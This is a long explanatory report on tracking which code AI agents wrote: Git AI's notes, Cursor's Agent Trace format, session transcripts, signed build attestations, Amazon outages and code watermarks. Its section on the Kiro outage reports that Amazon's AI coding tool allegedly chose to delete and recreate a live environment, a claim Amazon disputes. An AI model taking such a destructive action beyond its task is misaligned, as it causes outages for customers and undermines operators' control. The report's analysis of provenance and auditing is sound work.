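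The line numbers in a commit's note are valid only for that commit. If a colleague later adds 50 lines above a function that started at line 101, the function will start at line 151. The record still works after such insertions because git blame can report both the commit that last changed the function's first line and that line's number in that commit, 101. The command `git-ai blame` looks up line 101 in that commit's note and shows the agent's name in place of the developer's.

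An ordinary `git clone` doesn't download notes. Git AI fetches them itself, but a company that copies the repository without Git AI gets the code without the record of which lines AI wrote.

### Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a specification, not a program. The company behind the Cursor editor published it in January as a draft for comment. It defines a record in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A record for the album function, with invented values, might look like this:

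```json
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "7d0c2f4e-51aa-4b0e-9c1d-2f6f0a3b8e11",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-02T09:15:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "(commit ID)" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "albums.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "https://example.com/conversations/81",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-1" },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 101,
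        "end_line": 140,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:4c81d02e"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The contributor type can be human, AI, mixed or unknown. The content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text of the range. A tool can recognise the lines after they have moved, even to another file, by computing the same fingerprint from their text.

Many of these fields are optional, including the model, the hash and the commit ID. The shortest valid record gives a file and a range of lines but not the commit needed to find them. A contributor of type "human" has no field for a name, so the person's identity has to come from the commit. The format also has no field for the code's reviewer.

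By design, Agent Trace also doesn't track legal ownership, copyright, the training data behind the output, or code quality, or define where tools should store the records. Cursor expects implementations to handle rebases and merges differently, and says their approaches may influence later versions.

The specification was still at version 0.1.0 in November 2026, with a small error uncorrected. Its rule for the version field accepts only two-part numbers such as 1.0, so a strict checker would reject the specification's own examples.

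A larger problem is that Cursor's sample code for writing records labels new lines with the previous commit's ID. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* (2026), a hands-on test by a Japanese developer, points out that the code looks up the current Git commit right after an edit, before the new lines have been committed. An investigator who uses git blame to find the commit that added those lines will find no record under its ID, unless the tool has corrected the link.

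### Who uses them

In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) listed Agent Trace under "Assess" and advised teams that adopt coding agents to evaluate tools that implement it. Thoughtworks saw early signs of adoption, with support from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode, and named Git AI as an implementation. However, the notes described in Git AI's documentation use Git AI's own format. In June, Classmethod found no standard tool for reading Agent Trace records and no built-in support in Git.

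Git AI probably has more users. Its home page, *Track AI Code all the way to production*, mentions hundreds of engineering teams, though that figure comes from the seller. At least one other tool, TraceVault (in its source file *gitai.rs*), can read Git AI's notes.

Git AI now belongs to OpenAI, one of the companies whose agents Git AI's paid version compares. *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), from the news digest Four Signals, reported in September that OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders to help show what its agent Codex is worth to customers. The extension is still open source, so outsiders can check how it counts.

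Among smaller tools, agentdiff writes records in the Agent Trace format, signs them so that others can detect tampering, and includes roughly the first 100 characters of the prompt. An overview page also titled *Git AI* contrasts line-level tools with git-memento, which keeps conversations, and Entire.io, which keeps whole sessions.

### Edits that change the text

Suppose the developer's branch has three commits: the agent's 40 lines with a trailer, then the developer's edits, then the formatter's changes.

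After the second commit, git blame attributes the 8 rewritten lines to the developer's commit, which has no trailer, and the other lines to the agent's. Line ranges give the same result because their lookup also starts from git blame, and for a partial rewrite that result is correct. The content hash does worse because it covers the whole range, so changing one character stops it from identifying any of the lines, including those nobody touched.

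Renaming a variable also moves every line that mentions it to the developer's commit, although the logic is still the agent's.

The formatter can do this to the whole function, and Git's option for skipping a formatting commit helps only until the squash merge. A hash could still match after reformatting if the tool ignored spacing when computing it, but the specification doesn't mention this.

It is unclear how well Git AI handles formatters. The 1.0 announcement gave surviving reformats as a goal, but as of January 2026, *Compatibility and Limitations* listed formatters among the things that break attribution. A later entry in the *Changelog* mentions a new automatic test for reformatting by several users, but not how much it covers. If the agent runs the formatter itself, Git AI's rule for shell commands implies that the agent gets credit for every line the formatter changes, including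 lines a person wrote.

### Edits that change the history

Git identifies each commit by an ID computed from its content, its message and the commits before it. Three common operations produce commits with new IDs. Amending replaces the latest commit with a corrected one, rebasing replays a branch's commits on top of newer code, and cherry-picking copies a commit to another branch.

A trailer usually survives all three because Git carries over the commit message, but a record filed under the old commit ID doesn't, since git blame now leads to the new ID. A content hash still matches if the text is the same, but a tool has to search for the lines instead of following a link.

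Git AI watches for these operations and writes new notes, usually within a tenth of a second. After a rebase, it goes through the new commits in order and matches their lines to the notes from the old branch. Classmethod avoided part of the problem by using Jujutsu, an alternative to Git in which each change keeps the same ID when someone amends or rebases it.

A squash merge is harder because the tool has to combine several records whose line numbers may not match. Suppose the developer's second commit also adds 3 lines at the top of `albums.py`. In the squashed commit, the function fills lines 104 to 143. If the tool copied the original range of 101–140, it would credit the agent with the 3 lines above the function and miss the function's last 3, so it has to recalculate the range.

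Many squash merges also happen where a local tool can't detect them. In *Attributing a commit to a different author*, a discussion among developers of the LLVM compiler project, one participant explains that GitHub's squash button essentially creates a new commit. GitHub does this on its own servers, and the extension runs on the developer's computer, so Git AI needs an automated job that runs when the merge happens. Teams reported that squash merges, rebases and contributions from forks (separate copies of a repository) had dropped notes or attached them wrongly. Git AI (2026) announced fixes for these cases on 8 June.

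Other designs use something more durable than the commit ID. agentdiff gives each record a permanent ID and states that a record "is never lost" when commit IDs change, but somebody still has to match the record's old line numbers to the new commit. *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* (Morrison, 2026) describes a signature that covers the hash of the project's files instead of the commit ID. The signature stays valid when only the commit message is amended, but not after a rebase onto newer code, which also changes the files.

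### Moving and pasting code

If the developer moves the function to `deletion.py`, git blame normally treats the lines as new and attributes them to the commit that moved them. Neither the trailer nor the line range then links the moved lines to the agent. Git blame has an option that searches for moved and copied lines, but a person or tool has to turn it on.

Git AI's developers promised in the 1.0 announcement that authorship would survive copying and pasting within a project, but their limitations page marked this as unsupported. They later removed copy detection from one part of the tool because it left gaps in some commits. The current list of known gaps also includes renaming a file with `git mv`.

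Cursor added content hashes so that tools could find code after it moves. To find a 40-line function in a file of 1,000 lines, a tool would hash all 961 blocks of 40 consecutive lines, which is very little work for a computer. But a small edit can stop the hash of a long range from matching, and hashes of short ranges match by accident. A hash of the single line `return None` would match the same line in thousands of places, most of them unrelated to the agent. In June, Classmethod noted that Cursor's sample code didn't write content hashes at all.

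Git AI counts code pasted from a chat window or a website as the developer's own work, because no agent edited the file.

The table shows what each operation does on its own. The column for Git AI follows its documentation.

| Operation | Trailer | Line range filed under a commit ID | Git AI's notes | Hash of the 40 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | Lost for changed lines | Lost for changed lines | Changed lines go to the developer | Breaks |
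| Rewrite 8 lines | Kept for the other 32 | Kept for the other 32 | Kept for the other 32 | Breaks |
| Reformat | Lost for changed lines | Lost for changed lines | Unclear | Breaks |
| Amend the message | Kept, unless someone deletes it | Lost | Moved to the new commit | Matches |
| Rebase | Kept | Lost | Moved to the new commits | Matches, unless a conflict changes the text |
| Cherry-pick | Copied | Missing for the copy | Copied | Matches |
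| Squash merge | Often lost | Lost | Merged, but a merge on a website needs the extra job | Matches |
| Rename the file | Kept | Kept, under the old path | Known gap with `git mv` | Matches |
| Move to another file | Lost | Lost | Unclear | Matches, if the indentation stays the same |
| Paste from a chat window | Only if the developer adds one | None | Counts as the developer's | None |

In the album example, the developer does several of these things in a row. After the edits, the hash no longer matches, and the squash merge then separates the line ranges from their commits. Only a tool that updates its records at each step could still identify the agent's lines.

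### Whose line is it?

Even a tool that never lost a record would need a rule for lines that both a person and a model have edited. Git AI credits the last one to change the line. In an example from its documentation, Alice writes a line that sets x to 1, Cursor changes the value to 2, and Git AI attributes the line to Cursor.

That seems fair when the value is the point of the line. It works less well for the album function. Suppose that renaming the variables touched 12 lines besides the 8 that the developer rewrote. The agent's share then depends on the rule:

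- Counting whoever wrote the line first, the agent wrote all 40 lines, or 100%.
- Counting whoever wrote the present logic, it wrote 32, or 80%.
- Counting whoever changed the line last, it wrote 20, or 50%.

If the formatter then touched every line and the tool credited those changes to the developer, the last figure would fall to zero.

The opposite error is also possible, as with SZZ. If the developer had written the function by hand and an agent had later adapted 30 of its 40 lines to a new storage system, Git AI would credit those 30 lines to the agent, even though the developer forgot the ownership check.

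Agent Trace's "mixed" type for such code covers both human-edited AI output and AI-edited human code, which are nearly opposite cases for someone tracing a bug's origin. The specification sets no threshold for how much editing makes code mixed, so one tool could call the album function mixed while another records 32 lines as AI and 8 as human.

Git AI has also changed what it counts. An older project description, Git AI's *git-ai*, included a separate number for mixed lines in the tool's statistics, but in a later version the statistics count only human and AI lines. A team comparing its AI share over time would have to check that the definition had stayed the same.

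No single rule for attributing edited lines suits every use. A reviewer mainly wants to know which lines no person has thought about, and a line in which someone only renamed a variable may still be one of them. An investigator wants to know who introduced the faulty behaviour, possibly several edits ago. Git AI helps a little with this because its comparison of two versions also shows who wrote each deleted line, so the investigator can go back one edit at a time.

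### How accurate the records are

Git AI's home page responds to the question "How accurate is Git AI?" by explaining the method and stating that attribution survives all the usual Git operations, but it gives no error rate. Cursor's specification doesn't give one either, but it defines a format, so any error rate would depend on the tools that use it.

A tool can make errors when it captures an edit and when it carries the record forward, and Git AI's changelog has examples of both. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, the Codex desktop app and Cursor each changed the names of their editing tools, and each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI's developers adapted. Some teams also lost attributions after capture, when their systems were under heavy load. In repositories with around 1,000 commits an hour, developers' notes were sent to the same place on the server at the same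 time, and some never arrived. Git AI now offers a separate store for such projects.

In June 2026, svarlamov (2026) replaced the Git AI code that tracks authorship through rebases, squashes and similar operations, and added a fuzzer, which runs random sequences of these operations and checks the result. The fuzzer found several attribution bugs, which the same change fixed. This is the best evidence that Git AI's records survive history edits, and it is better than most such tools offer. But the sequences are artificial, and the developers use the fuzzer to find bugs, not to estimate how often real commits contain errors. It also can't show whether Git AI originally captured the right lines when a person and an agent edited at the same time.

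Classmethod's small demonstration covered four changes. In one, an AI wrote lines 1–6 of a file and a person then added a function at the end. The display correctly marked only the AI's lines. According to the article, the recorded range would have been wrong if the person had inserted code in the middle, because nothing updates the range before the commit. In another trial, the hook recorded lines 1–5 for the first edit and lines 5–9 for the second, so both ranges included line 5.

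Most of the known failures make AI code look human or leave it without a record. satyamtg (2026), in *fix*, a proposed change to Git AI's code, describes copies of a repository that lacked some older commits, where the statistics command either failed or reported no AI lines. A manager who reads "0 AI lines" cannot tell that the records were missing. Git AI is therefore more reliable when it credits a line to a model than when it credits one to a person.

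A fair test would use coding sessions in which the researchers know who wrote each line. They would put the code through the operations in the table, then compare the records with the known authorship. The test would need to include pasted code, formatters and merges on a website, since the documentation is weakest on those.

### The line that nobody wrote

Even perfect line records have the same gap as git blame when the fault is missing code. For the album function, they would show that the agent wrote the lines around the missing ownership check, but not whether the developer had asked for the check.

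Git AI links each of the agent's lines to the session that produced it, and the transcript of that session might help explain a bug. Its `/ask` command lets a developer put questions about the code to an agent that can read the transcript. The agent's answer is only its interpretation of the conversation, so an investigator would want to read the original.

Someone investigating a bug may not be able to recover the conversation that produced the code. Without a shared store, the transcript exists only on the developer's computer, which the company may have wiped by then. agentdiff keeps 100 characters of the prompt in the repository, where they are safer, but the excerpt could easily end before the developer mentions a relevant detail such as ownership. In a recent version of Git AI's product for teams, only the person who ran a session can read its raw transcript. That protects employees'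 privacy, but it also lets the developer whose work is in question decide whether anyone else sees the evidence.

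## Audit trails that companies keep for AI-written changes

After the stranger deletes the albums, the photo company's Git history leads to one squash-merged commit under the developer's name. But the company can also keep records outside the repository. It runs or rents the coding agent, the code review site, and the servers that build and release the software, all of which can produce logs.

The TODO Group (2026), a network of open source offices at companies and other organisations, says that months after a merge, an auditor, customer or security team may ask whether a person or a model wrote the code, which tools and instructions played a part, what checks ran, who approved the result, and whether they can verify the evidence themselves. Running the same prompt again may produce different code, so the company needs evidence that it saved when the change was made.

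### Session transcripts

The most detailed evidence is the transcript of the agent's session. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a common format for these transcripts in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, an early draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The record holds the person's messages, the model's replies, and each tool call, with its input and result. It also identifies the model and can include the agent's version and the commit that was current during the session.

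The developer's messages would show whether anyone asked for an ownership check in the album function, and the tool calls would show which files the agent read. If one of those files contained a similar function with the check, the agent had an example to follow but still left the check out. If none did and the developer never mentioned ownership, the instructions were probably part of the problem.

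The format can also record the model's reasoning, but some providers encrypt it, which may leave no readable text. Even readable reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at the code.

Transcripts can also record tests. GitHub's logs for its Copilot cloud agent show the tools the agent used to check its work, which can include automated tests and linters (programs that look for common mistakes). An investigator could search these logs for a test that tried to delete another customer's album.

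### The agent's identity

When an agent works under a developer's account, the company's logs record its actions under the developer's name. GitHub's cloud agent has its own identity. Since March 2026, its commit messages have also included a trailer with a link to the session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). An investigator can therefore trace a line of code to its commit and then to the session log, unless a squash merge has dropped the trailer.

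GitHub signs these commits and displays them as "Verified" on its site. The badge confirms where the commit came from, but not whether the code works.

The cloud agent's logs cover only work done on GitHub's servers. In July 2026, GitHub began a public preview that gives some enterprise customers access to session data from all Copilot clients, according to AInauten's summary, *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*. A company with that access doesn't have to rely on a transcript stored on one employee's computer.

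Giving an agent its own identity also allows it to have separate permissions. A company can let a developer change its live systems and block the developer's agent from doing so, but only if those systems can tell the developer and the agent apart.

### Retention, personal data and passwords

A transcript helps only if it still exists when someone needs it. Birkholz and colleagues compare how long several sets of rules require organisations to keep logs:

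| Rules | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI systems | 6 months |
| PCI DSS, for payment card data | 12 months, with 3 months immediately accessible |
| FedRAMP, for cloud services used by US federal agencies | 12 months in active storage and 18 in cold storage |

They recommend keeping agent sessions for at least 12 months. The stranger deleted the albums nine months after the merge, so a company that kept transcripts for six months would have lost this one. Twelve months would have been enough here, but some flaws stay in the code for longer.

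Keeping transcripts longer also means keeping more sensitive material. Birkholz and colleagues warn that prompts and tool results may contain personal data. If the agent tested the album function on a copy of the real database, the transcript may contain customers' names. If it opened a configuration file, anyone who can read the transcript may be able to read the database password.

Once a company signs a transcript, removing secrets from it is harder, because any change invalidates the signature. The company can remove secrets before it signs, or restrict access to the transcript and sign only its digest, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. But whoever removes secrets before signing could also remove an embarrassing prompt.

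SLSA's *Source*, part of a framework for protecting software against tampering, lets an organisation erase content from Git history for legal or privacy reasons under a documented process. It recommends that an administrator and at least one other authorised person approve each removal, and that the organisation log it. The same rule would suit transcripts, because it would prevent a developer from deleting the evidence alone.

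### How an attestation works

An attestation is a signed, verifiable statement about how a company or project produced a piece of software. The open framework in-toto defines a common form for these statements in its *Statement layer specification*. Each statement has a subject, which identifies a file by its digest, and a predicate, which contains a claim about that file, for example about a test, a security scan or a build.

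SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines the usual predicate for builds. With invented values, a shortened statement for the photo service might look like this:

```json
{
  "_type": "(in-toto statement, version 1)",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "photo-service.tar.gz",
    "digest": { "sha256": "(digest of the file)" }
  }],
  "predicateType": "(SLSA provenance, version 1)",
  "predicate": {
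    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "(standard release build)",
      "externalParameters": { "repository": "photo-service", "ref": "main" },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{ "digest": { "gitCommit": "(commit ID)" } }]
    },
    "runDetails": { "builder": { "id": "(build platform)" } }
  }
}
```

The build platform produces the statement, and a customer or a program checks it later:

1. The platform fetches a commit and builds the release file from it.
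2. It computes the file's digest and fills in the statement, including the commit and its own identity.
3. It signs the statement. On GitHub, according to Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates*, the build job uses its own identity to obtain a short-lived certificate from the signing service Sigstore.
4. The verifier computes the digest of the file it received and compares it with the one in the statement.
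5. The verifier checks that the platform is on its list of trusted builders, that the signature is valid, and that the repository and build settings match what it expected. SLSA recommends these three checks.

If everything matches, the verifier knows which platform built the file, which source it used, and that nobody has changed the file since. The photo company could use this to establish which commit was running on the day of the deletions. The standard fields identify the commit, but they don't show who wrote the code in it, whether a model helped or whether anyone reviewed it.

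The signature is a separate layer around the statement. According to DevGuard's documentation, it establishes only who signed the statement and that the content is unaltered. If the signer was mistaken, the verifier receives a false statement with a valid signature.

### Valid signatures on malicious packages

A package can carry a valid signature and still be malicious. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, which makes JavaScript libraries, and the packages carried valid attestations (SLSA, 2026). The attack did not depend on AI-written code.

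The attackers opened a pull request that ran their code inside TanStack's automation. That code placed malicious files in a cache that the release process later used. During the release, the attackers' code copied the token that identified the build job and used it to publish and sign packages as TanStack. The packages' attestations accurately listed the builder, the repository and the release process, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages.

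SLSA grades builds by level. TanStack's attestations met Level 2, which requires a hosted build platform and signed provenance. Level 3 also requires the platform to prevent builds from altering each other's caches or accessing the signing credentials. The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this attack. The project has an interest in that conclusion, but its rules do explicitly forbid this kind of cache poisoning.

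Ordinary monitoring could also have caught the attack. Both release runs failed, yet packages appeared during them, and an alert for that combination would have flagged the problem within minutes.

### Signing a record of AI use

Some projects now try to include AI use in signed records. Attested Delivery's *ADR 0005* (2026), a design decision for one project's release process, describes one method. A script on the developer's computer adds trailers to each commit that list the AI tool, the session ID and how the developer used AI. The build process copies these into the `externalParameters` field of the SLSA statement and signs the statement.

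The signature protects the trailers only from the build onward, so a developer could have edited them before then. If the script fails, the commit goes through without any AI trailers. The scheme provides cryptographic evidence of AI's role only for commits that an autonomous agent makes inside GitHub's build system. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* makes the general point that "populating a field does not prove its value".

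SLSA's provenance format recommends that verifiers reject unexpected entries in `externalParameters`, so a strict verifier would refuse a release with an AI label in that field unless someone had configured it to accept the label.

Other designs attach a statement directly to the commit. Patchwork, a small open source tool, uses the in-toto format to link an agent's session to a Git commit. A draft *Predicate Specification* (2026) adds the agent's instructions and whether a person approved the result.

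The TODO Group's example is OpenFab, an experimental project that turns a request into a specification with checks a machine can run. It then writes the code, runs the checks and signs a record if they pass. That record is only as reliable as the specification. If OpenFab turned "let users delete an album" into checks that the photos and the album's entry disappear, the album function would pass them all.

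### Signed approvals

OpenFab can also require several people to approve a change, so that nobody merges their own work, and it records their approvals. At its highest source level, SLSA version 1.2 similarly requires two "trusted persons" to agree to each change on a protected branch, either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers. The hosting platform, not the developer, issues the evidence of how the change was made.

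SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so how many colleagues have to review an agent's code depends on whose name it is uploaded under. If Copilot uploads the album function under its own name, two people have to review it. If an agent on the developer's computer uploads it under the developer's name, the developer counts as the first person and only one colleague has to review it, even if the developer never read the code.

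An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates dependencies, but SLSA requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An agent that follows any instruction its user types does not fit that description well.

SLSA guards against one common gap by requiring the colleague to review the code again if the developer changes it after approval. Reviews should also cover security. But the platform can record only that the reviewer approved, so the record is the same whether they spent an hour on the function or approved it after ten seconds.

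### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Failures at Amazon show why access to the records matters. In December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lost access to a cost-tracking tool in one mainland China region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to Gizmodo, unnamed employees told the newspaper that Kiro had responded to a problem by choosing to "delete and recreate the environment".

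Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same result. It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

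The two accounts agree on much of what happened and differ mainly over what to call the cause. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, adds that AWS gave AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineer didn't need the second approval AWS would normally require. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This suggests that the process was part of the cause, however much the engineer or the tool also contributed.

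A published session log could settle some of this by showing what the engineer asked for, whether Kiro requested permission before deleting anything, and whether the engineer granted it. Amazon's reply gives its conclusions but no log. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident, and outsiders can't check that either.

### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in a week, including a six-hour incident in which customers couldn't check out. A briefing note for an internal meeting mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the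 loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

The deletion may have removed an embarrassing finding or corrected a draft that was wrong. The newspaper saw both versions of the note, but nobody outside Amazon has seen the incident reports behind it.

Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. In the same reply, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. The label "user error" leaves out the tool's bad advice, the outdated wiki, and the lack of a limit on the damage, all of which Amazon itself described.

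The two accounts conflict partly because they counted different things. The briefing note covered incidents going back to the third quarter, while Amazon's reply covered outages within about a week. The note also referred to AI-assisted changes, a wider category than AI-written code. If the engineer had typed a command that an AI suggested, a line-by-line authorship record would correctly have listed the engineer as the author but omitted the AI's part.

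The reports also conflict over a new rule. The Financial Times story, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reports that senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing such a requirement, as *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports. If the rule existed, it would have the same weakness as open source disclosure rules, because it would depend on engineers admitting they had used AI.

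Incident databases can repeat one side of a dispute over an outage. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry that doesn't represent the organisation's official view, attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and lists AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies both points. Entries like this one reflect press reports, so counting them wouldn't reliably show how many outages AI-written code has caused.

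A company's own account is still useful, especially when the company admits something unflattering, like the outdated wiki, or describes a change it has made. The account is weaker evidence about a cause the company denies, and Amazon has a commercial interest in Kiro's reputation. These cases also can't show how often AI causes failures, because companies don't publish every outage and nobody has compared these outages with ones that followed changes made without AI.

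### The share of code written by AI

Companies also publish figures for the share of their code that AI writes. To calculate this share, a company has to choose what to count and what to divide by. It could count lines an agent inserted, lines that were still there at the commit, or whole commits that AI contributed to. It could leave out tests, automatically generated files, or code that engineers later deleted.

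*ADR 0005* shows how much a convention can matter. It gives commits full weight if a tool reported the AI use itself, a weight of 0.5 if the developer attested to pasting from a chatbot, and 0.25 if software only detected a paste. These weights express confidence and serve to group commits for analysis, but a company could also use them to calculate a share. Suppose it has 100 commits:

| Type of commit | Number | Weight | Contribution |
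|---|---|---|---|
| AI use reported by a tool | 40 | 1.00 | 40 |
| Attested paste from a chatbot | 20 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Detected paste from a chatbot | 20 | 0.25 | 5 |
| No sign of AI | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted share is 55%. If the company counts only the first group, the share is 40%, and if it counts every commit with a sign of AI, the share is 80%. Counting lines instead of commits would give another result, depending on how the tool credits edited lines.

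Even a carefully calculated share of AI-written code can't show where a particular bug came from. If AI wrote 90% of a company's lines, the faulty one could still be in the other 10%. The share also doesn't identify the model, the session or the person who approved the change. A company that can calculate the share from records of individual lines should give an investigator those records instead.

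Some figures measure only whether developers use AI tools. Amazon requires 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools at least once a week, according to *Amazon's Blame Game* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Register. A developer who asks one question a week counts the same as one whose agent writes every line. The engineer who followed the advice from the outdated wiki would also count, although Amazon says AI wrote none of the code involved.

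## Watermarks and detectors tested on edited code

A company may delete its transcripts, and a squash merge may drop an agent's trailer, but the code stays in the repository. If the text of the album function showed that a model had written it, the photo company wouldn't need those records to find that out. Researchers have tried two ways to tell from code whether a model wrote it. A watermark is a pattern deliberately added to generated code so that a program can find it later. A style detector relies on unplanned differences between AI and human code.

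### How a statistical watermark works

Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. In KGW, a widely copied watermark, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to choose a group of preferred tokens, then makes those tokens a little more likely. The group changes at every step, so a reader without the key sees no obvious pattern.

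A detector with the key repeats the sorting and counts the preferred tokens. Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *CODE ACROSTIC*, give the usual formula:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, g is the number of preferred tokens, and γ is the fraction that would be preferred by chance. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations between g and the number expected by chance.

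Suppose γ is 0.5 and a program has 200 tokens. Chance alone would give about 100 preferred tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the detector counts 130, or 65%, z is 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked program in 50,000 would score that high.

If a developer replaces the second half of the program, the first 100 tokens still include about 65 preferred ones, and the new tokens include about 50 by chance. The expected count falls to 115 and z to 2.1, a score that about 2% of unmarked programs would reach. Scattered changes weaken the watermark more, because the preferred group for each token depends on the token before it. If the developer replaced a random half of the tokens, only a quarter of the tokens would be original and follow an original one. The expected count would then be about 108, and z would be 1.1.

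Short programs are harder to identify even if nobody edits them. A function of 40 tokens with the same 65% share has 26 preferred tokens and a z-score of only 1.9.

An investigator who doesn't know which model to suspect has to try several watermark keys, which raises the risk of a false match. With 20 keys and a 2% chance of a false match on each, the chance of at least one is about 33%.

### Why code is harder to mark than prose

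A 65% share is difficult to reach in code. A writer can often continue a sentence in dozens of ways, but a programmer must close every open bracket and use the same name for a variable each time. Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Zero Knowledge Verifiable Watermarking of Code LLMs with ML/Crypto Co-Design* that this lack of free choices leaves little room for a good watermark.

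A watermark that favours its preferred tokens too strongly can break the program. Zhang and colleagues tested the KGW watermark on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. With the watermark, the model solved only 43% of the exercises it had solved without one. SWEET, a variant that marks only tokens where the model has a real choice, raised this to 83%. SWEET detected 59% of the marked programs and wrongly flagged 2% of the unmarked ones.

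STONE, another variant, leaves syntax tokens unmarked. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, tested it on 820 short, unedited programs. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it detected 42.8% of the watermarked programs.

Many studies report the AUROC, which makes detectors look better. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked program scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. STONE's AUROC was 0.87 in the same test where it missed more than half of the marked programs.

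### Marks added to finished code

Other watermarking methods rewrite the code after generation instead of influencing the model's choices. Many pieces of code have an equivalent form. For example, `x = x + 1` can become `x += 1`, and a variable named `num_val` can be renamed `NumVal`. Each choice can store part of a hidden message without changing what the program does.

RoSeMary, Zhang and colleagues' system, uses a trained neural network to make these choices and stores four bits in each function, enough for 16 different messages. Choi and colleagues store 24 bits, enough for about 17 million messages, so the message can identify the model. They spread each bit over several places in the file and recover it by majority vote. If an edit changes one of three votes, the other two still give the correct bit, and an error-correcting code repairs some of the bits that the vote gets wrong.

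These systems need enough places in the code to hide a message. *MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that uses variable names and code structure. With a four-bit message lengthened to seven bits for error correction, it could mark 361 of 760 programs. When an agent changes three lines of an existing file, such a system has almost nowhere to hide a message.

A watermark added after code is written shows only that someone with the key ran the marking program on it. People had written 1,250 of the 1,750 files in the test by Choi and colleagues, who marked those files as easily as the AI-written ones. To conclude that a model wrote the code, an investigator has to trust that the company marks only its model's output.

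In a third approach, Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWaRL*, trained the model itself to write working code that a companion detector recognises.

### Comments and formatting

Lin and colleagues tested watermark detection on code alone, without the surrounding explanations and comments. They used a small model's answers to the 164 HumanEval exercises and applied the same z threshold to every method.

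| Watermark | Detected with comments and explanations | Detected from code alone |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | 24.4% | 17.1% |
| SWEET | 87.2% | 16.5% |
| EWD, a refinement of SWEET | 87.2% | 20.7% |
| Code Acrostic, their own | 85.4% | 34.8% |

Most of the watermark evidence for SWEET and EWD was in the prose accompanying the code. Developers who copy a function out of a chat window usually leave that prose behind, so the evidence can disappear even when nobody is hiding anything. Lin and colleagues designed Code Acrostic to mark only tokens that follow certain words in the code, where many continuations are possible. It still missed almost two thirds of the programs.

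Reformatting hardly affects watermarks that use the program's structure. Nie and colleagues ran marked programs through a standard Python formatter, and MATRIX still detected 97% to 100% of them. Choi and colleagues read their mark from the program's parsed structure, which doesn't include spacing or comments, so editing them can't change it. These watermarks survive reformatting better than line-by-line records, which a formatter can wipe out.

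### Renaming and refactoring

Renaming variables, as the developer in the album example did, affects these systems very differently. After random renaming, Nie and colleagues detected 96% to 99% of programs marked with their own method but only 21% of those marked by SWEET. Zhang and colleagues report that RoSeMary's AUROC fell from 0.97 but stayed above 0.93 when half of the variables were renamed. Javidnia and colleagues also found little loss for SWaRL when half were renamed.

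Choi and colleagues found that their identifier survives more variable renames in larger files. Their smallest files average 42 lines and 12 variables, about the size of the album function. They recovered the identifier from 98.4% of these files after four renames, but from only 1.6% after eight. In files averaging 463 lines, they recovered nearly all identifiers even after 32 renames. Their system also stores part of the message in naming styles, so a team that requires one style for all variables would damage the watermark during ordinary work.

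Nie and colleagues also ran watermarked programs through a tool that refactors code by fixed rules, and MATRIX still detected 92% to 98% of them. Choi and colleagues changed every instance of one pattern at a time, such as the order of the two sides in a sum. Depending on the pattern, between 42% and 100% of identifiers survived in the smallest files, and at least 82% survived in the largest.

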